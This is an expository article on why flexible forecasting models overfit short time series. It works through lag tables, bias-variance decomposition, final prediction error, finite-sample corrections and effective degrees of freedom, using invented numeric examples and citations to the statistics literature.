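# Why flexible forecasting models overfit short time series

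## Forecasting a series from its own past

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, such as a shop's monthly sales or a river's daily flow. Time series forecasting predicts future values, usually from patterns in past ones. A common problem is overfitting, in which a model fits the past values so closely that it reproduces their random variation as well as their patterns, making its forecasts worse. The risk is greatest for flexible models, which can fit many different patterns, and it grows as the series gets shorter.

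Whether a series is short depends on how many observations it has relative to the number of quantities a model must estimate, and on how strong the pattern is. In studies of the problem, short series often have between 20 and 150 values. Series of this length are common. Ten years of monthly sales make 120 observations, and a yearly record that began in 1950 still has fewer than 80. It is also hard to get more data, because another ten years of monthly sales takes ten years to record, whereas more photographs for training an image classifier can be collected when they are needed.

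In the simplest setting, the analyst has only the series $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call the last known value the forecast origin and the distance from there into the future the forecast horizon, $h$. Noise is the part of the next value that no rule based on the past could predict. The expected squared error of a one-step forecast cannot be lower than the variance of this noise, σ².

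In-sample error is a model's error on the observations the analyst used to fit it. Out-of-sample error is its error on later observations left out of the fitting, and is the one that matters to anyone relying on the forecast. Overfitting produces a gap between the two.

### Turning a series into a table

A lag is an earlier value of the series used as an input. Once the analyst has chosen the number of lags, $p$, forecasting becomes regression, the task of predicting one column of a table from the others. *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2019) points out that any regression algorithm can then be used. A model that predicts the next value from the last $p$ values is an autoregressive model, whether its rule is linear or much more complicated.

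Take the invented series 12, 15, 14, 18, 17, 21, 19, 24 and let $p = 2$. Each row of the table holds one value to predict and the two values just before it:

| Value to predict, $y_t$ | One step earlier, $y_{t-1}$ | Two steps earlier, $y_{t-2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15 | 12 |
| 18 | 14 | 15 |
| 17 | 18 | 14 |
| 21 | 17 | 18 |
| 19 | 21 | 17 |
| 24 | 19 | 21 |

The numbers 12 and 15 never appear in the left-hand column, because neither has two values before it. Eight observations therefore give six rows, and in general $n$ observations give $n - p$ rows. To forecast the ninth value, the analyst gives the model the two most recent observations, 24 and 19.

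Each extra lag removes a row of data and adds at least one quantity to estimate. A straight-line rule with $p$ lags and a constant has $p + 1$ coefficients, so two lags require estimating three coefficients from six rows, and four lags require estimating five from four rows. In the four-lag case, infinitely many settings of the coefficients give an in-sample error of zero, but their forecasts of the ninth value differ. The rows also overlap. With two lags, the 18 in the fourth position of the series appears in three of the six rows, so the rows carry less information than six separate experiments would.

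### The methods and their shapes

A model's functional form is the set of shapes its prediction rule can take. Forecasting methods differ widely in functional form, as the eight-number series can illustrate.

The naive forecast repeats the last observation without estimating anything, so it gives 24 for the ninth value and for every value after that. For a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus noise, this is the best possible forecast, and Hewamalage and colleagues add that any method that seems to beat it on such a series does so by chance. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. In the example from the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, the forecast for next January is last January's observation. The invented series alternates between low and high values, so with a cycle of two, the seasonal naive forecast for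 the ninth value is 19.

Exponential smoothing predicts with a weighted average of all past values, whose weights shrink by a constant factor with each step back in time. If the weights halve at each step and the average starts from the first value, the forecast is 21.4. The simplest version predicts the same value for every future period. Others add a trend, a seasonal pattern or both, and *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a study of retail forecasting, describes a taxonomy of 12 such combinations. The analyst estimates the few smoothing parameters from in-sample fits, as the review *Operational Research* (2023) explains.

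Linear autoregression multiplies each lag by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant:

$$\hat{y}_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p}$$

Least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. For the table above, it gives $c = 2.84$, $\phi_1 = -0.12$ and $\phi_2 = 1.12$, which produce a forecast of 21.2. The rule is a flat surface over the lags, but its forecasts can curve over time. For example, Yule's 1927 model, described in the online text *Autoregressive Models*, is a linear rule with two lags that generates waves. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) extends linear autoregression by first replacing the values with their step-to-step differences, more than once if necessary, until the series stops drifting. It then uses past forecast errors as inputs alongside the lags.

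A nearest-neighbour method finds the rows in the table whose lags are closest to the current ones and averages the values that followed them. The row closest to (24, 19) is (21, 17), and 19 followed it, so with a single neighbour the forecast is 19. The forecasting rule is a step function of the lags, and with one neighbour it can have as many steps as the table has rows.

Regression trees also produce steps, but they cut the table at thresholds. The best single cut here separates rows by whether the value two steps earlier exceeds 17.5. Rows above the threshold average 22.5 and rows below it average 17. The case being forecast is above the threshold, so its forecast is 22.5. Further cuts divide the rows into smaller groups and produce finer steps. A random forest smooths the steps by averaging many trees, each grown on a random resample of the rows.

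Trees and nearest neighbours forecast by averaging past outcomes, so they cannot predict a value outside the range of those outcomes. This is a serious handicap for a series that climbs as this one does. Hewamalage and colleagues show machine learning models failing in this way on a steadily rising series when the analyst has not differenced it first.

Gaussian process regression starts with a probability distribution over possible curves and updates it with the observed data. The analyst chooses a kernel, a formula for how similar the outputs at two points should be given how close their inputs are. A linear kernel produces a straight line, and other kernels can produce smooth or jagged curves. The data then determine which curve of that kind to use.

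A neural network passes the lags through a layer of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the lags and applies a curved function to it, and the output combines the results. With enough units, the network can approximate almost any continuous function of the lags. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, used a network with up to five lags and $2N + 1$ hidden units for $N$ lags. With five lags, this network has 11 hidden units and 78 weights, including a constant for each unit, while a linear autoregression on the same lags has six coefficients.

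### One step ahead and several

A one-step forecast predicts only the next value, while a multi-step forecast predicts further ahead. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) describes five strategies for making a multi-step forecast from a table of lags. The two basic ones are the recursive and direct strategies.

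The recursive strategy fits a single one-step model and feeds its forecasts back in as inputs. The linear autoregression above gives 21.2 for the ninth value. Putting 21.2 and 24 into the same formula gives 27.1 for the tenth. Any error in the first forecast carries into the second, and once the horizon exceeds the number of lags, every input is a forecast. Ben Taieb and colleagues consider this accumulation of errors the strategy's main weakness.

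The direct strategy fits a separate model for each horizon and predicts only from real observations, so errors don't accumulate. However, longer horizons leave fewer rows for training. With two lags, the eight-number series offers six rows for predicting one step ahead, five for two steps and four for three. The models are also fitted independently, and Ben Taieb and colleagues warn that this can produce a broken curve where the best forecast is a smooth trend. Neither strategy is well suited to a short series.

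### Measuring forecast error

An average error of 40 units is large for a series with values in the tens but small for one with values in the millions. Comparisons across many series therefore use error measures without units, and two of these dominate the literature on short series.

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, divides each miss by the average size of the actual value and the forecast. For $k$ forecasts,

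$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{k}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+k}\frac{2\,|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{|y_t| + |\hat{y}_t|}$$

The mean absolute scaled error, MASE, divides the average miss by the average in-sample miss of a naive forecast on the same series:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+k}|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

Here $m$ is the length of the seasonal cycle, and $m = 1$ gives the ordinary naive forecast. Suppose the ninth value of the invented series is 22. The naive forecast of 24 misses by 2, so its sMAPE is 200 × 2 / 46, or 8.7%. The seven step-to-step changes in the series average 2.86, so the forecast's MASE is 2 / 2.86, or 0.70.

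Both measures have flaws. sMAPE slightly favours methods that forecast too high. When the true value is 100, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 110 scores 9.5%. It also breaks down near zero, which is why Cerqueira and colleagues did not use it. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE as a replacement that avoids such failures. They interpret a MASE of 2 to mean that out-of-sample errors are on average about twice the naive method's one-step in-sample errors. A MASE above 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean a forecast is poor at a long horizon, since the denominator comes from the easier task of predicting one step ahead. On a very short series, the denominator is also an average of only a few changes, seven in this case, so it is itself strongly affected by chance.

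### What is assumed and how much is estimated

By custom, exponential smoothing and ARIMA are "statistical" methods, while neural networks, trees and most of the rest are "machine learning". Linearity does not separate the two groups well, although Makridakis and colleagues distinguish them by calling statistical methods linear and machine learning methods non-linear. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) points out that exponential smoothing with a damped trend is not linear in any meaningful way, and that some machine learning methods, such as linear support vector regression, are. Cerqueira and colleagues call the split "often a bit artificial" and include a penalised linear regression in their own list of machine learning methods. Analysts can also difference a series before applying any method, although people sometimes treat differencing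 as ARIMA's special advantage.

Januschowski and colleagues offer a more useful distinction between model-driven and data-driven methods, based on how much the analyst assumes before seeing the data. An analyst who assumes that the trend is a straight line has to estimate only its slope and starting level. A few observations are enough for that, but more observations won't correct the forecast if the trend isn't straight. An analyst who assumes little has to estimate the shape of the trend too, which takes more data. Januschowski and colleagues also note that models with the wrong structure sometimes forecast better than models with the right one. Counting coefficients gives a first idea of how much a method estimates, though only a rough one for trees and networks.

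One hypothesis is that flexible methods do badly on short series because they model accidents of the sample. A small table of lags contains coincidences, such as a run of high values that happened to follow a particular pair of lagged values. A flexible rule can fit these coincidences, which a straight line mostly cannot. Doing so lowers its in-sample error, just as fitting a real pattern would, so the fitting process cannot distinguish the two. The coincidences do not recur, so forecasts based on them miss. The extreme case is the nearest-neighbour rule with one neighbour, where every row in the table is its own closest match and the in-sample error is therefore zero however noisy the series is.

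Faraway and Chatfield fitted neural networks to a well-known series of airline data in the 1990s and found that a network that fits well may forecast poorly. Cerqueira and colleagues later proposed that small samples were why machine learning methods had performed worse than simpler ones in the comparison by Makridakis and colleagues. Januschowski and colleagues still considered it an open problem how much data is needed to avoid overfitting in forecasting.

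A poor forecast from a flexible method is weak evidence of overfitting by itself, because such methods can fail for other reasons. For example, a decision tree fitted to a rising series forecasts too low because it cannot predict a value above the highest in its training data. Testing the method on series of different lengths helps separate the two explanations. If overfitting is to blame, the flexible method's disadvantage should shrink as observations accumulate, whereas a tree fitted to an undifferenced rising series will keep forecasting too low at any length.

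## Bias, variance and noise in a forecast

The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. Bias is the difference between a model's average fit, over many possible samples, and the true rule. Variance is the error caused by the fitted model changing from one possible sample to another, and overfitting raises forecast error by increasing it. Variance has no simple formula for many flexible methods, but for a linear autoregression it depends, to a good approximation, only on the noise, the number of coefficients and the number of observations.

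### Splitting the expected error

Let $x$ stand for the lags that go into a forecast, and let $f(x)$ be the average of the values that could follow them. This average is the true rule, and no other function of the lags has a smaller expected squared error. The next value is

$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance σ². The analyst does not know $f$ and fits a model to a sample $D$ of $n$ observations, which gives the forecast $\hat f(x; D)$. A different sample would have given a different forecast from the same lags.

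The derivation takes two steps. To begin with, hold the sample and the lags fixed and average only over the noise in the next value. The miss is $\varepsilon + (f(x) - \hat f(x; D))$. Squaring it produces a cross term, $2\varepsilon\,(f(x) - \hat f(x; D))$, which averages to zero because the new noise has mean zero and is independent of everything in the sample. This leaves

$$E_\varepsilon\big[(y - \hat f(x; D))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x; D)\big)^2$$

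Now average over samples. Imagine that the process runs again and again, each time producing a new series of $n$ values, and that the analyst refits the model every time. Call the average of all these forecasts $\bar f(x) = E_D[\hat f(x; D)]$. The gap between the true rule and any one forecast is $(f(x) - \bar f(x)) + (\bar f(x) - \hat f(x; D))$. The part in the left-hand brackets is the same for every sample and the other part averages to zero, so the cross term disappears again:

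$$E_D E_\varepsilon\big[(y - \hat f(x; D))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x) - f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{E_D\big[(\hat f(x; D) - \bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

A further average over the lags $x$ gives a single figure for the method.

Suppose the true rule gives 20 for the current lags and the noise has variance 9. Over many samples, a model's forecasts average 21, with a standard deviation of 2. Its expected squared error is 14, the sum of the noise variance (9), the squared bias (1) and the variance of the forecasts (4). Bias and variance describe a fitting procedure over many possible samples, so an analyst with one series, who sees only one of those forecasts, cannot tell from it how much error to expect from each source.

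Statisticians knew about the conflict between bias and variance by the 1950s. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) applied it to neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. At the time, these networks seemed to offer a way to learn a task from examples without anyone writing down its rules. The paper argued that a network able to approximate a wide range of rules must be sensitive to the peculiarities of its training data, and therefore needs a lot of data. It described machines dedicated to a particular task as "harder to build but easier to train."

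Geman and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with a curve fitted to noisy points. A curve that passes through every point has no bias at those points, because the noise averages to zero, but its variance there is the full noise variance σ². A curve chosen before seeing any data has no variance, and its bias is the difference between the analyst's guess and the true curve.

The decomposition allows bias to rise as a model becomes more flexible. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) gives an example using nearest neighbours, with 100 training examples, five inputs and a noise variance of 25. At inputs in the training data, using a single neighbour gives no bias, because each point is its own nearest neighbour. At new inputs, the nearest neighbour is some distance away, where the true rule has a different value, and averaging several neighbours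 can cancel part of the mismatch. Between one and ten neighbours, using more of them lowered both bias and variance. An intermediate number was best even when Curth removed the noise.

Forecasts usually use new inputs, because the current lags rarely match an earlier row exactly. A very flexible method can therefore have both high bias and high variance. A linear autoregression behaves more conventionally. The best rule with three lags is never worse than the best rule with two, because the extra coefficient can be zero.

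### What each coefficient costs

Estimating a mean is the simplest example of overfitting. Suppose a process with a true mean of 11 produces two observations, 10 and 14. The sample mean is 12, and the squared errors average 4 around it but 5 around the true mean. Because the sample mean minimizes the average squared error on the sample, the in-sample error is, on average, too low as an estimate of the noise variance, σ². Over many such pairs, the in-sample error averages half of σ², while the expected squared error on a new observation is 1.5σ².

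The same thing happens with $p$ coefficients. To keep the count simple, suppose the mean of the series is known to be zero, so that the model needs no constant and $p$ lags mean $p$ coefficients. Suppose also that the model includes every lag that matters, so there is no bias. Treat the $n$ noise values as a vector in $n$-dimensional space. Its expected squared length is $n\sigma^2$, spread evenly over all directions. Each coefficient lets the fitted values move in one more direction, so least squares absorbs the noise in $p$ directions and leaves the other $n - p$ in the residuals. Dividing by $n$ gives

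$$\text{expected in-sample error} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{p}{n}\right)$$

The absorbed noise is now part of the model. When the model predicts new outcomes at the same inputs, the old noise is still in its predictions, and the new outcomes have noise of their own. The old noise adds $p\sigma^2/n$ to the average squared error:

$$\text{expected out-of-sample error} \approx \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n}\right)$$

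Training error and prediction error move in opposite directions because the noise that a coefficient removes from the residuals is added to later predictions. The gap between them is $2\sigma^2 p/n$, which Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, call the optimism of the fit.

A different way of estimating the coefficients would not remove this excess error in general. Bach (2020) proves in *Learning theory from first principles* that with Gaussian noise and fixed inputs, every estimation method has an excess error of at least $\sigma^2 p/n$ for some values of the true coefficients. Least squares has exactly that excess error for all values. A method can do better only by favouring some values over others, which means assuming something about the true coefficients.

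If only the last two values in a series of 40 observations help to predict the next, a model with two lags has an expected squared error of 0.95σ² in sample and 1.05σ² out of sample. With ten lags, eight of them useless, the figures are 0.75σ² and 1.25σ². Both models can represent the true rule, so the whole difference between them is variance. An analyst comparing in-sample errors would choose ten lags, because the error is 21% lower, and would get forecasts with an expected squared error 19% higher.

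Each coefficient in this example adds σ²/40 to the expected out-of-sample error, whether or not its lag matters. Only a useful lag offsets this increase by removing bias. With 400 observations, the increase is a tenth as large, and the eight useless lags hardly matter. The expected error is then 1.025σ² for the ten-lag model and 1.005σ² for the two-lag model.

### Final prediction error

The out-of-sample formula contains σ², which the analyst doesn't know. The in-sample error offers a way to estimate it. Write $\hat\sigma^2$ for the mean squared residual. Its expected value is $\sigma^2(1 - p/n)$, so dividing it by $1 - p/n$ gives an estimate of σ² that is right on average. Putting that estimate into the out-of-sample formula gives

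$$\text{FPE} = \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{1 - p/n}\left(1 + \frac{p}{n}\right) = \hat\sigma^2\,\frac{n + p}{n - p}$$

This is the final prediction error (FPE), which Akaike (1969) proposed in *Fitting Autoregressive Models for Prediction* for choosing the number of lags. Existing procedures relied on a series of significance tests, and analysts had little basis for setting the significance levels. Akaike replaced the tests with an estimate of prediction error. The analyst fits every number of lags up to some limit, computes FPE for each and keeps the model with the lowest value. Akaike's version subtracts the sample mean first and counts it as one more coefficient, so it has $p + 1$ where the formula above has $p$. He published the theoretical and empirical basis for the procedure a year later, and his better-known information criterion, AIC, applies a closely related penalty.

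In the 40-observation example, the two-lag model has an expected $\hat\sigma^2$ of 0.95σ², and multiplying by 42/38 gives 1.05σ². The ten-lag model has an expected $\hat\sigma^2$ of 0.75σ², and multiplying by 50/30 gives 1.25σ². Both corrected values match the out-of-sample errors, and the smaller model now ranks ahead of the larger one.

These are averages, and on a single series $\hat\sigma^2$ may be well above or below its expected value. FPE is lower for the ten-lag model than for the two-lag model only if the ten-lag model's in-sample error is less than 66% of the two-lag model's. Eight useless lags bring it down to about 79% on average, so selection by FPE will usually exclude them. In some samples, however, they will fit the noise well enough by chance to be included.

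FPE also penalises a model with too few lags. Its residuals contain the effect of the missing lags as well as noise, so $\hat\sigma^2$ is too high. Akaike describes the minimum of FPE as a point where the model has no significant bias and the error from estimating its coefficients is not yet too big.

### Too many coefficients for the sample

All of this relies on $p$ being small compared with $n$. When Akaike tried the method on three real series of 511, 511 and 524 observations, it selected 15, 13 and 5 lags, or at least 30 observations per lag. The ten-lag model in the example above has four observations per lag.

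The out-of-sample formula came from predicting new outcomes at old inputs. A forecaster has new inputs as well, and Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares this never lowers the expected error. They also calculate the increase exactly for independent Gaussian inputs. It is an extra variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n}\cdot\frac{p + 1}{n - p - 1}$$

Adding this to the original $\sigma^2 p/n$ gives $\sigma^2 p/(n - p - 1)$, so the exact expected error for a correct linear model is

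$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n - p - 1}\right)$$

provided that $p$ is less than $n - 1$. With 40 observations, the two formulas agree closely for a couple of coefficients and then separate:

| Coefficients, $p$ | In-sample error | Out-of-sample, large-sample formula | Out-of-sample, exact for independent Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95σ² | 1.05σ² | 1.05σ² |
| 10 | 0.75σ² | 1.25σ² | 1.34σ² |
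| 20 | 0.50σ² | 1.50σ² | 2.05σ² |
| 30 | 0.25σ² | 1.75σ² | 4.33σ² |
| 35 | 0.13σ² | 1.88σ² | 9.75σ² |
| 38 | 0.05σ² | 1.95σ² | 39σ² |

The large-sample formula cannot exceed 2σ² while $p$ is below $n$, which is far too low for the bottom of the table. As $p$ approaches $n$, some combination of the inputs barely varies within the sample, so least squares has almost no information about its effect and can produce an enormous estimate. Forecast errors are then enormous for new inputs in which that combination does vary. The case where $p$ exceeds $n$ is separate because least squares no longer has a unique solution.

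Bach shows the same failure in a small simulation. He drew noisy points from a quadratic curve and fitted a fifth-degree polynomial, which has six coefficients. With 1,000 points, the in-sample and out-of-sample errors were both 0.06, which suggests a noise variance of about 0.06. With ten points, they were 0.02 and 0.23. The formulas predict 0.024 and 0.096, so the in-sample error is about right, but the out-of-sample error is more than twice the large-sample approximation. Each figure comes from a single simulated sample, but the gap is in the direction expected from the exact Gaussian result.

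Real inputs can add more variance than Gaussian ones. In simulations with 100 observations and 50 correlated inputs, Rosset and Tibshirani found that the extra variance matched the formula very well for Gaussian and evenly spread inputs, but was considerably larger for inputs with heavier tails, where extreme values are more common. An economic series with a few large shocks, or a sales series with occasional promotions, is closer to the heavy-tailed case.

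### Predicting the same series

The lags in an autoregression are earlier outcomes, so the noise in one row of the table becomes part of the inputs in later rows. Even the in-sample formula is therefore only an approximation.

Akaike defined final prediction error for a model fitted to one series and used to forecast another, independent series generated by the same process. This simplifies the mathematics because the estimated coefficients are independent of the lagged values used in the forecast. In practice, almost everyone forecasts the same series they used to fit the model. A shop, for example, fits a model to its own sales and forecasts next month's sales from values that also helped determine the coefficients.

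The noise term survives this change intact, because the next value's noise is independent of the whole past. The estimation error is harder to deal with. Fuller and Hasza worked it out for stationary Gaussian autoregressions, taking the last $p$ values as given and dropping terms that shrink faster than $1/n$. (A stationary series is one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time.) Their result is similar to the usual regression formula, which for one lag and a mean of zero is

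$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{y_n^2}{\sum_t y_{t-1}^2}\right)$$

The sum in the denominator is roughly $n$ times the variance of the series. If the series ends one standard deviation from its mean, the estimation error is about σ²/n, as before. If it ends three standard deviations away, the estimation error is nine times as large, or 0.225σ² with 40 observations. The $p/n$ formula averages over calm and unusual endings, so it understates the estimation error in forecasts made just after something unusual has happened.

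For large samples, the average turns out to be the same for both kinds of prediction. Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order Selection for Same-Realization Predictions in Autoregressive Processes*, study stationary series that depend on infinitely many lags. They show that the expected error above σ² is approximately

$$\frac{k}{N}\sigma^2 + \text{error from the omitted lags}$$

where $k$ is the number of lags in the model and $N$ is the number of rows used for fitting. The expression holds for forecasting the same series and for forecasting an independent copy. Ing and Wei found this agreement "somewhat surprising", and they warn against assuming it elsewhere. Their proof also requires the largest number of lags under consideration to grow more slowly than the square root of $n$. The square root of 40 is about six, so a ten-lag model on 40 observations is not an obvious candidate for the result.

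The agreement fails for a random walk. If the analyst fits one lag, the estimation error in forecasting the same series is only about 15% of the estimation error in forecasting an independent copy. A likely reason is that an error in the coefficient affects the forecast most when the series is far from zero, and a series that has moved far from zero also lets the analyst estimate its coefficient more precisely. An independent copy can move far from zero while the fitted series stays close to it. Ing and Wei also cite Kunitomo and Yamamoto, who showed that the terms of order $1/n$ can differ substantially when a model has a fixed number of lags that is too small.

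Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2001), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Autoregressive Time Series Modeling*, do not rely on very large samples, but they estimate the coefficients from only the first half of the series to simplify the analysis. Kamila (2022), in *Data-driven model selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes*, obtained a bias-variance result that holds for finite $n$ when predicting the same series used to fit the model.

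*Finite Sample FPE and AIC Criteria for Autoregressive Model Order Selection* (Khorshidi and Karimi, 2009) corrects both formulas for very short series by counting rows instead of observations, which replaces $p/n$ with $p/(n - p)$. For ten lags and 40 observations, the expected out-of-sample error rises from 1.25σ² to 1.33σ². The corrected FPE multiplies the residual variance by $n/(n - 2p)$, which is 2 here, instead of the original 1.67.

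They tested the correction on simulated series of 20 values, fitting models with up to eight lags to the first 19 and using the last to measure the forecast error. A model with eight lags has only 11 rows from which to estimate its eight coefficients. For that model, FPE multiplies the residual variance by 2.5, and the corrected version multiplies it by 6.3. The corrected version was much closer to the true prediction error when the number of lags was not small relative to the sample.

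On series of pure noise with variance 1, always forecasting zero would give an expected squared error of 1. The models selected by FPE averaged 3.35, and those selected by the corrected version averaged 2.02. FPE's penalty is designed to prevent overfitting, but it was too small for a sample of 19, so the selected models did much worse than a constant forecast of zero. The correction still comes from a large-sample argument, which may be why it helped but didn't solve the problem.

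### Why a wrong model can forecast better

The models so far have included all the lags they need. Leaving out a lag that matters adds bias, but it also removes the variance that comes from estimating its coefficient. On a short series, this can reduce the forecast error by more than the bias increases it.

Suppose each value of a series is 0.1 times the previous value plus noise with variance σ². The true model has one lag, and estimating its coefficient from 40 observations adds about 0.025σ² to the expected squared error, bringing it to about 1.025σ². A model that always predicts the mean, zero, is wrong, but its squared bias averages only $0.1^2$ times the variance of the series, or about 0.010σ², so its expected squared error is lower, at about 1.010σ². If the analyst knew that the coefficient was exactly 0.1, the true model's error would be only σ². When the coefficient has to be estimated,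 the true model needs about 99 observations to match the wrong one.

This explains why, as Januschowski and colleagues remark, models with the wrong structure sometimes forecast better than models with the right one. Geman and colleagues similarly point out that, with a fixed sample, a model limited to a few coefficients may outperform a flexible method that could learn any rule given enough data, even when the smaller model cannot represent the true rule.

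A slightly richer case shows the balance shifting as lags accumulate. One of the processes that Goldenshluger and Zeevi simulate adds half of the previous period's noise to the current noise:

$$y_t = \varepsilon_t + 0.5\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

Written as an autoregression, this process needs infinitely many lags, with coefficients that halve in size at each step. Every autoregression that an analyst could fit to it is therefore wrong. The smallest error that each number of lags could achieve with perfect coefficients follows from the process itself, and multiplying it by $1 + p/n$, as in the reasoning behind FPE, gives the expected error with estimated coefficients. For 40 observations, in units of σ²:

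| Lags | Added by squared bias | Added by variance | Expected out-of-sample error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.250 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 1.076 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.051 | 1.063 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 1.078 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 1.101 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 1.250 |

The two-lag model forecasts best. The ten-lag model describes the process almost exactly, but it forecasts no better than a model that ignores the past. Under the exact Gaussian formula, which gives larger errors for large models, it would forecast worse than that model.

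With 400 observations, the best number of lags rises only to three. Goldenshluger and Zeevi show that such slow growth is general for processes whose coefficients fade quickly. As lags are added, the error from omitted lags shrinks geometrically and the estimation error grows in proportion to the number of lags, so the number that balances the two increases with the logarithm of $n$. For a process like this one, their rule gives three lags for 100 observations and six for 10,000.

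Dropping a lag entirely is also a rather crude way to reduce variance. Bach analyses ridge regression, which keeps every coefficient but shrinks them all towards zero, and shows that some shrinkage usually lowers the expected error even though it biases the estimates. The analyst has to choose how much to shrink, but the best amount depends on the noise variance and the true coefficients, which are both unknown.

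Correctly assuming the form of the process reduces the expected error further, because it leaves less to estimate from the same data. An analyst who knew that the series above was noise plus a fraction of the previous noise would have to estimate only that fraction. Estimating it would add about σ²/40, for an expected error of 1.025σ², which is lower than any autoregression in the table can reach.

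## What makes a functional form flexible

Overfitting depends on flexibility, which is how closely a model can follow the particular data it is fitted to. For a linear rule, the number of coefficients measures how much the analyst has to estimate from the data, but for other functional forms it can greatly overstate or understate that amount. Statisticians measure flexibility with effective degrees of freedom, which reflect how strongly the fitted values follow the observed ones.

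### Counting coefficients

A polynomial rule extends a linear autoregression with powers and products of the lags. With two lags and degree two, its terms are a constant, both lags, both squares and the product of the two lags, which makes six coefficients. In general, each term of a polynomial of degree $d$ in $p$ lags is a product of $d$ factors, and each factor is either one of the lags or the number 1. The order of the factors makes no difference, so the number of coefficients is

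$$\binom{p+d}{d}$$

| Lags, $p$ | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 21 | 56 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 286 |
| 12 | 13 | 91 | 455 |

A degree-three polynomial in ten lags has 286 coefficients: one for the constant, 10 for single lags, 55 for squares and products of two lags, and 220 for terms of degree three. Least squares needs at least 286 rows to determine them. With ten lags, that takes 296 observations, or almost 25 years of monthly data, and even then the model would fit every row exactly, including the noise.

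A polynomial forecast is non-linear in the lags, but it is still a weighted sum with one coefficient per term. The large-sample variance formula for linear rules therefore applies, and each coefficient adds about σ²/n to the expected error, whether it multiplies a lag or a cubed lag. Non-linearity alone adds little error. The rule $c + \phi y_{t-1}^2$ is curved, but it has only two coefficients, so estimating it adds about as much error as estimating a straight line with one lag. The ten-lag cubic adds much more because it has 286 coefficients to estimate.

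Counting coefficients measures flexibility less well for some other models. A nearest-neighbour rule has no coefficients, yet with one neighbour it reproduces every row of the table. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) gives ridge regression as an example of a model that is less flexible than its number of coefficients suggests, because it keeps every coefficient but restrains them all.

### How strongly a fit follows the data

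Suppose the noise in one row of the table had been slightly higher. A rigid model's fitted value for that row would hardly change, while a very flexible model's would rise by almost the full amount. Effective degrees of freedom add up this response over all $n$ rows:

$$\text{df} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat y_i,\, y_i)}{\sigma^2}$$

The covariance is over repeated samples with the same inputs and new noise.

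Efron introduced this definition in 1986, and Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, give a short proof of why it matters. Let $\mu_i$ be the true mean in row $i$. For a new outcome at the same inputs, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2 + E(\mu_i - \hat y_i)^2$, because the new noise is independent of the fit. For the outcome used in fitting, the noise and the fitted value are related, so the expected squared error is lower by $2\,\text{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i)$. Averaging over the rows gives

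$$\text{expected error on new outcomes} - \text{expected in-sample error} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\text{df}$$

This is the optimism formula for least squares with df in place of $p$, and it holds for any fitting method. A method with 7.5 effective degrees of freedom has the same gap between the two errors as least squares would have with 7.5 coefficients. In *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) show that this comparison can be used to define effective degrees of freedom.

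Many methods produce fitted values that are weighted sums of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Their effective degrees of freedom are the sum, over all rows, of the weight each row's outcome has in its own fitted value. For least squares, this sum is $p$, the number of coefficients. In a nearest-neighbour rule with $k$ neighbours, each row is one of its own neighbours and has a weight of $1/k$, so the sum over $n$ rows is $n/k$. On the six-row table from the eight-number series, a linear rule with two lags and a constant has 3 effective degrees of freedom. The nearest-neighbour rule has 6 with one neighbour and 2 with three.

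### Shrinking coefficients and stopping early

Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on their size:

$$\sum_{i}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j}\phi_j^2$$

Its effect depends on the singular values $d_1, \dots, d_p$ of the lag columns, which measure how much the rows vary along $p$ perpendicular directions. Along each direction, ridge regression keeps a fraction $d_j^2/(d_j^2 + \lambda)$ of the least-squares fit. Its effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these fractions:

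$$\text{df} = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2 + \lambda}$$

The effective degrees of freedom of a ridge regression fall from $p$ towards zero as the penalty $\lambda$ rises, although the model still has $p$ coefficients. The penalty shrinks the coefficients most in directions where the lags barely vary, which are the directions least squares estimates worst.

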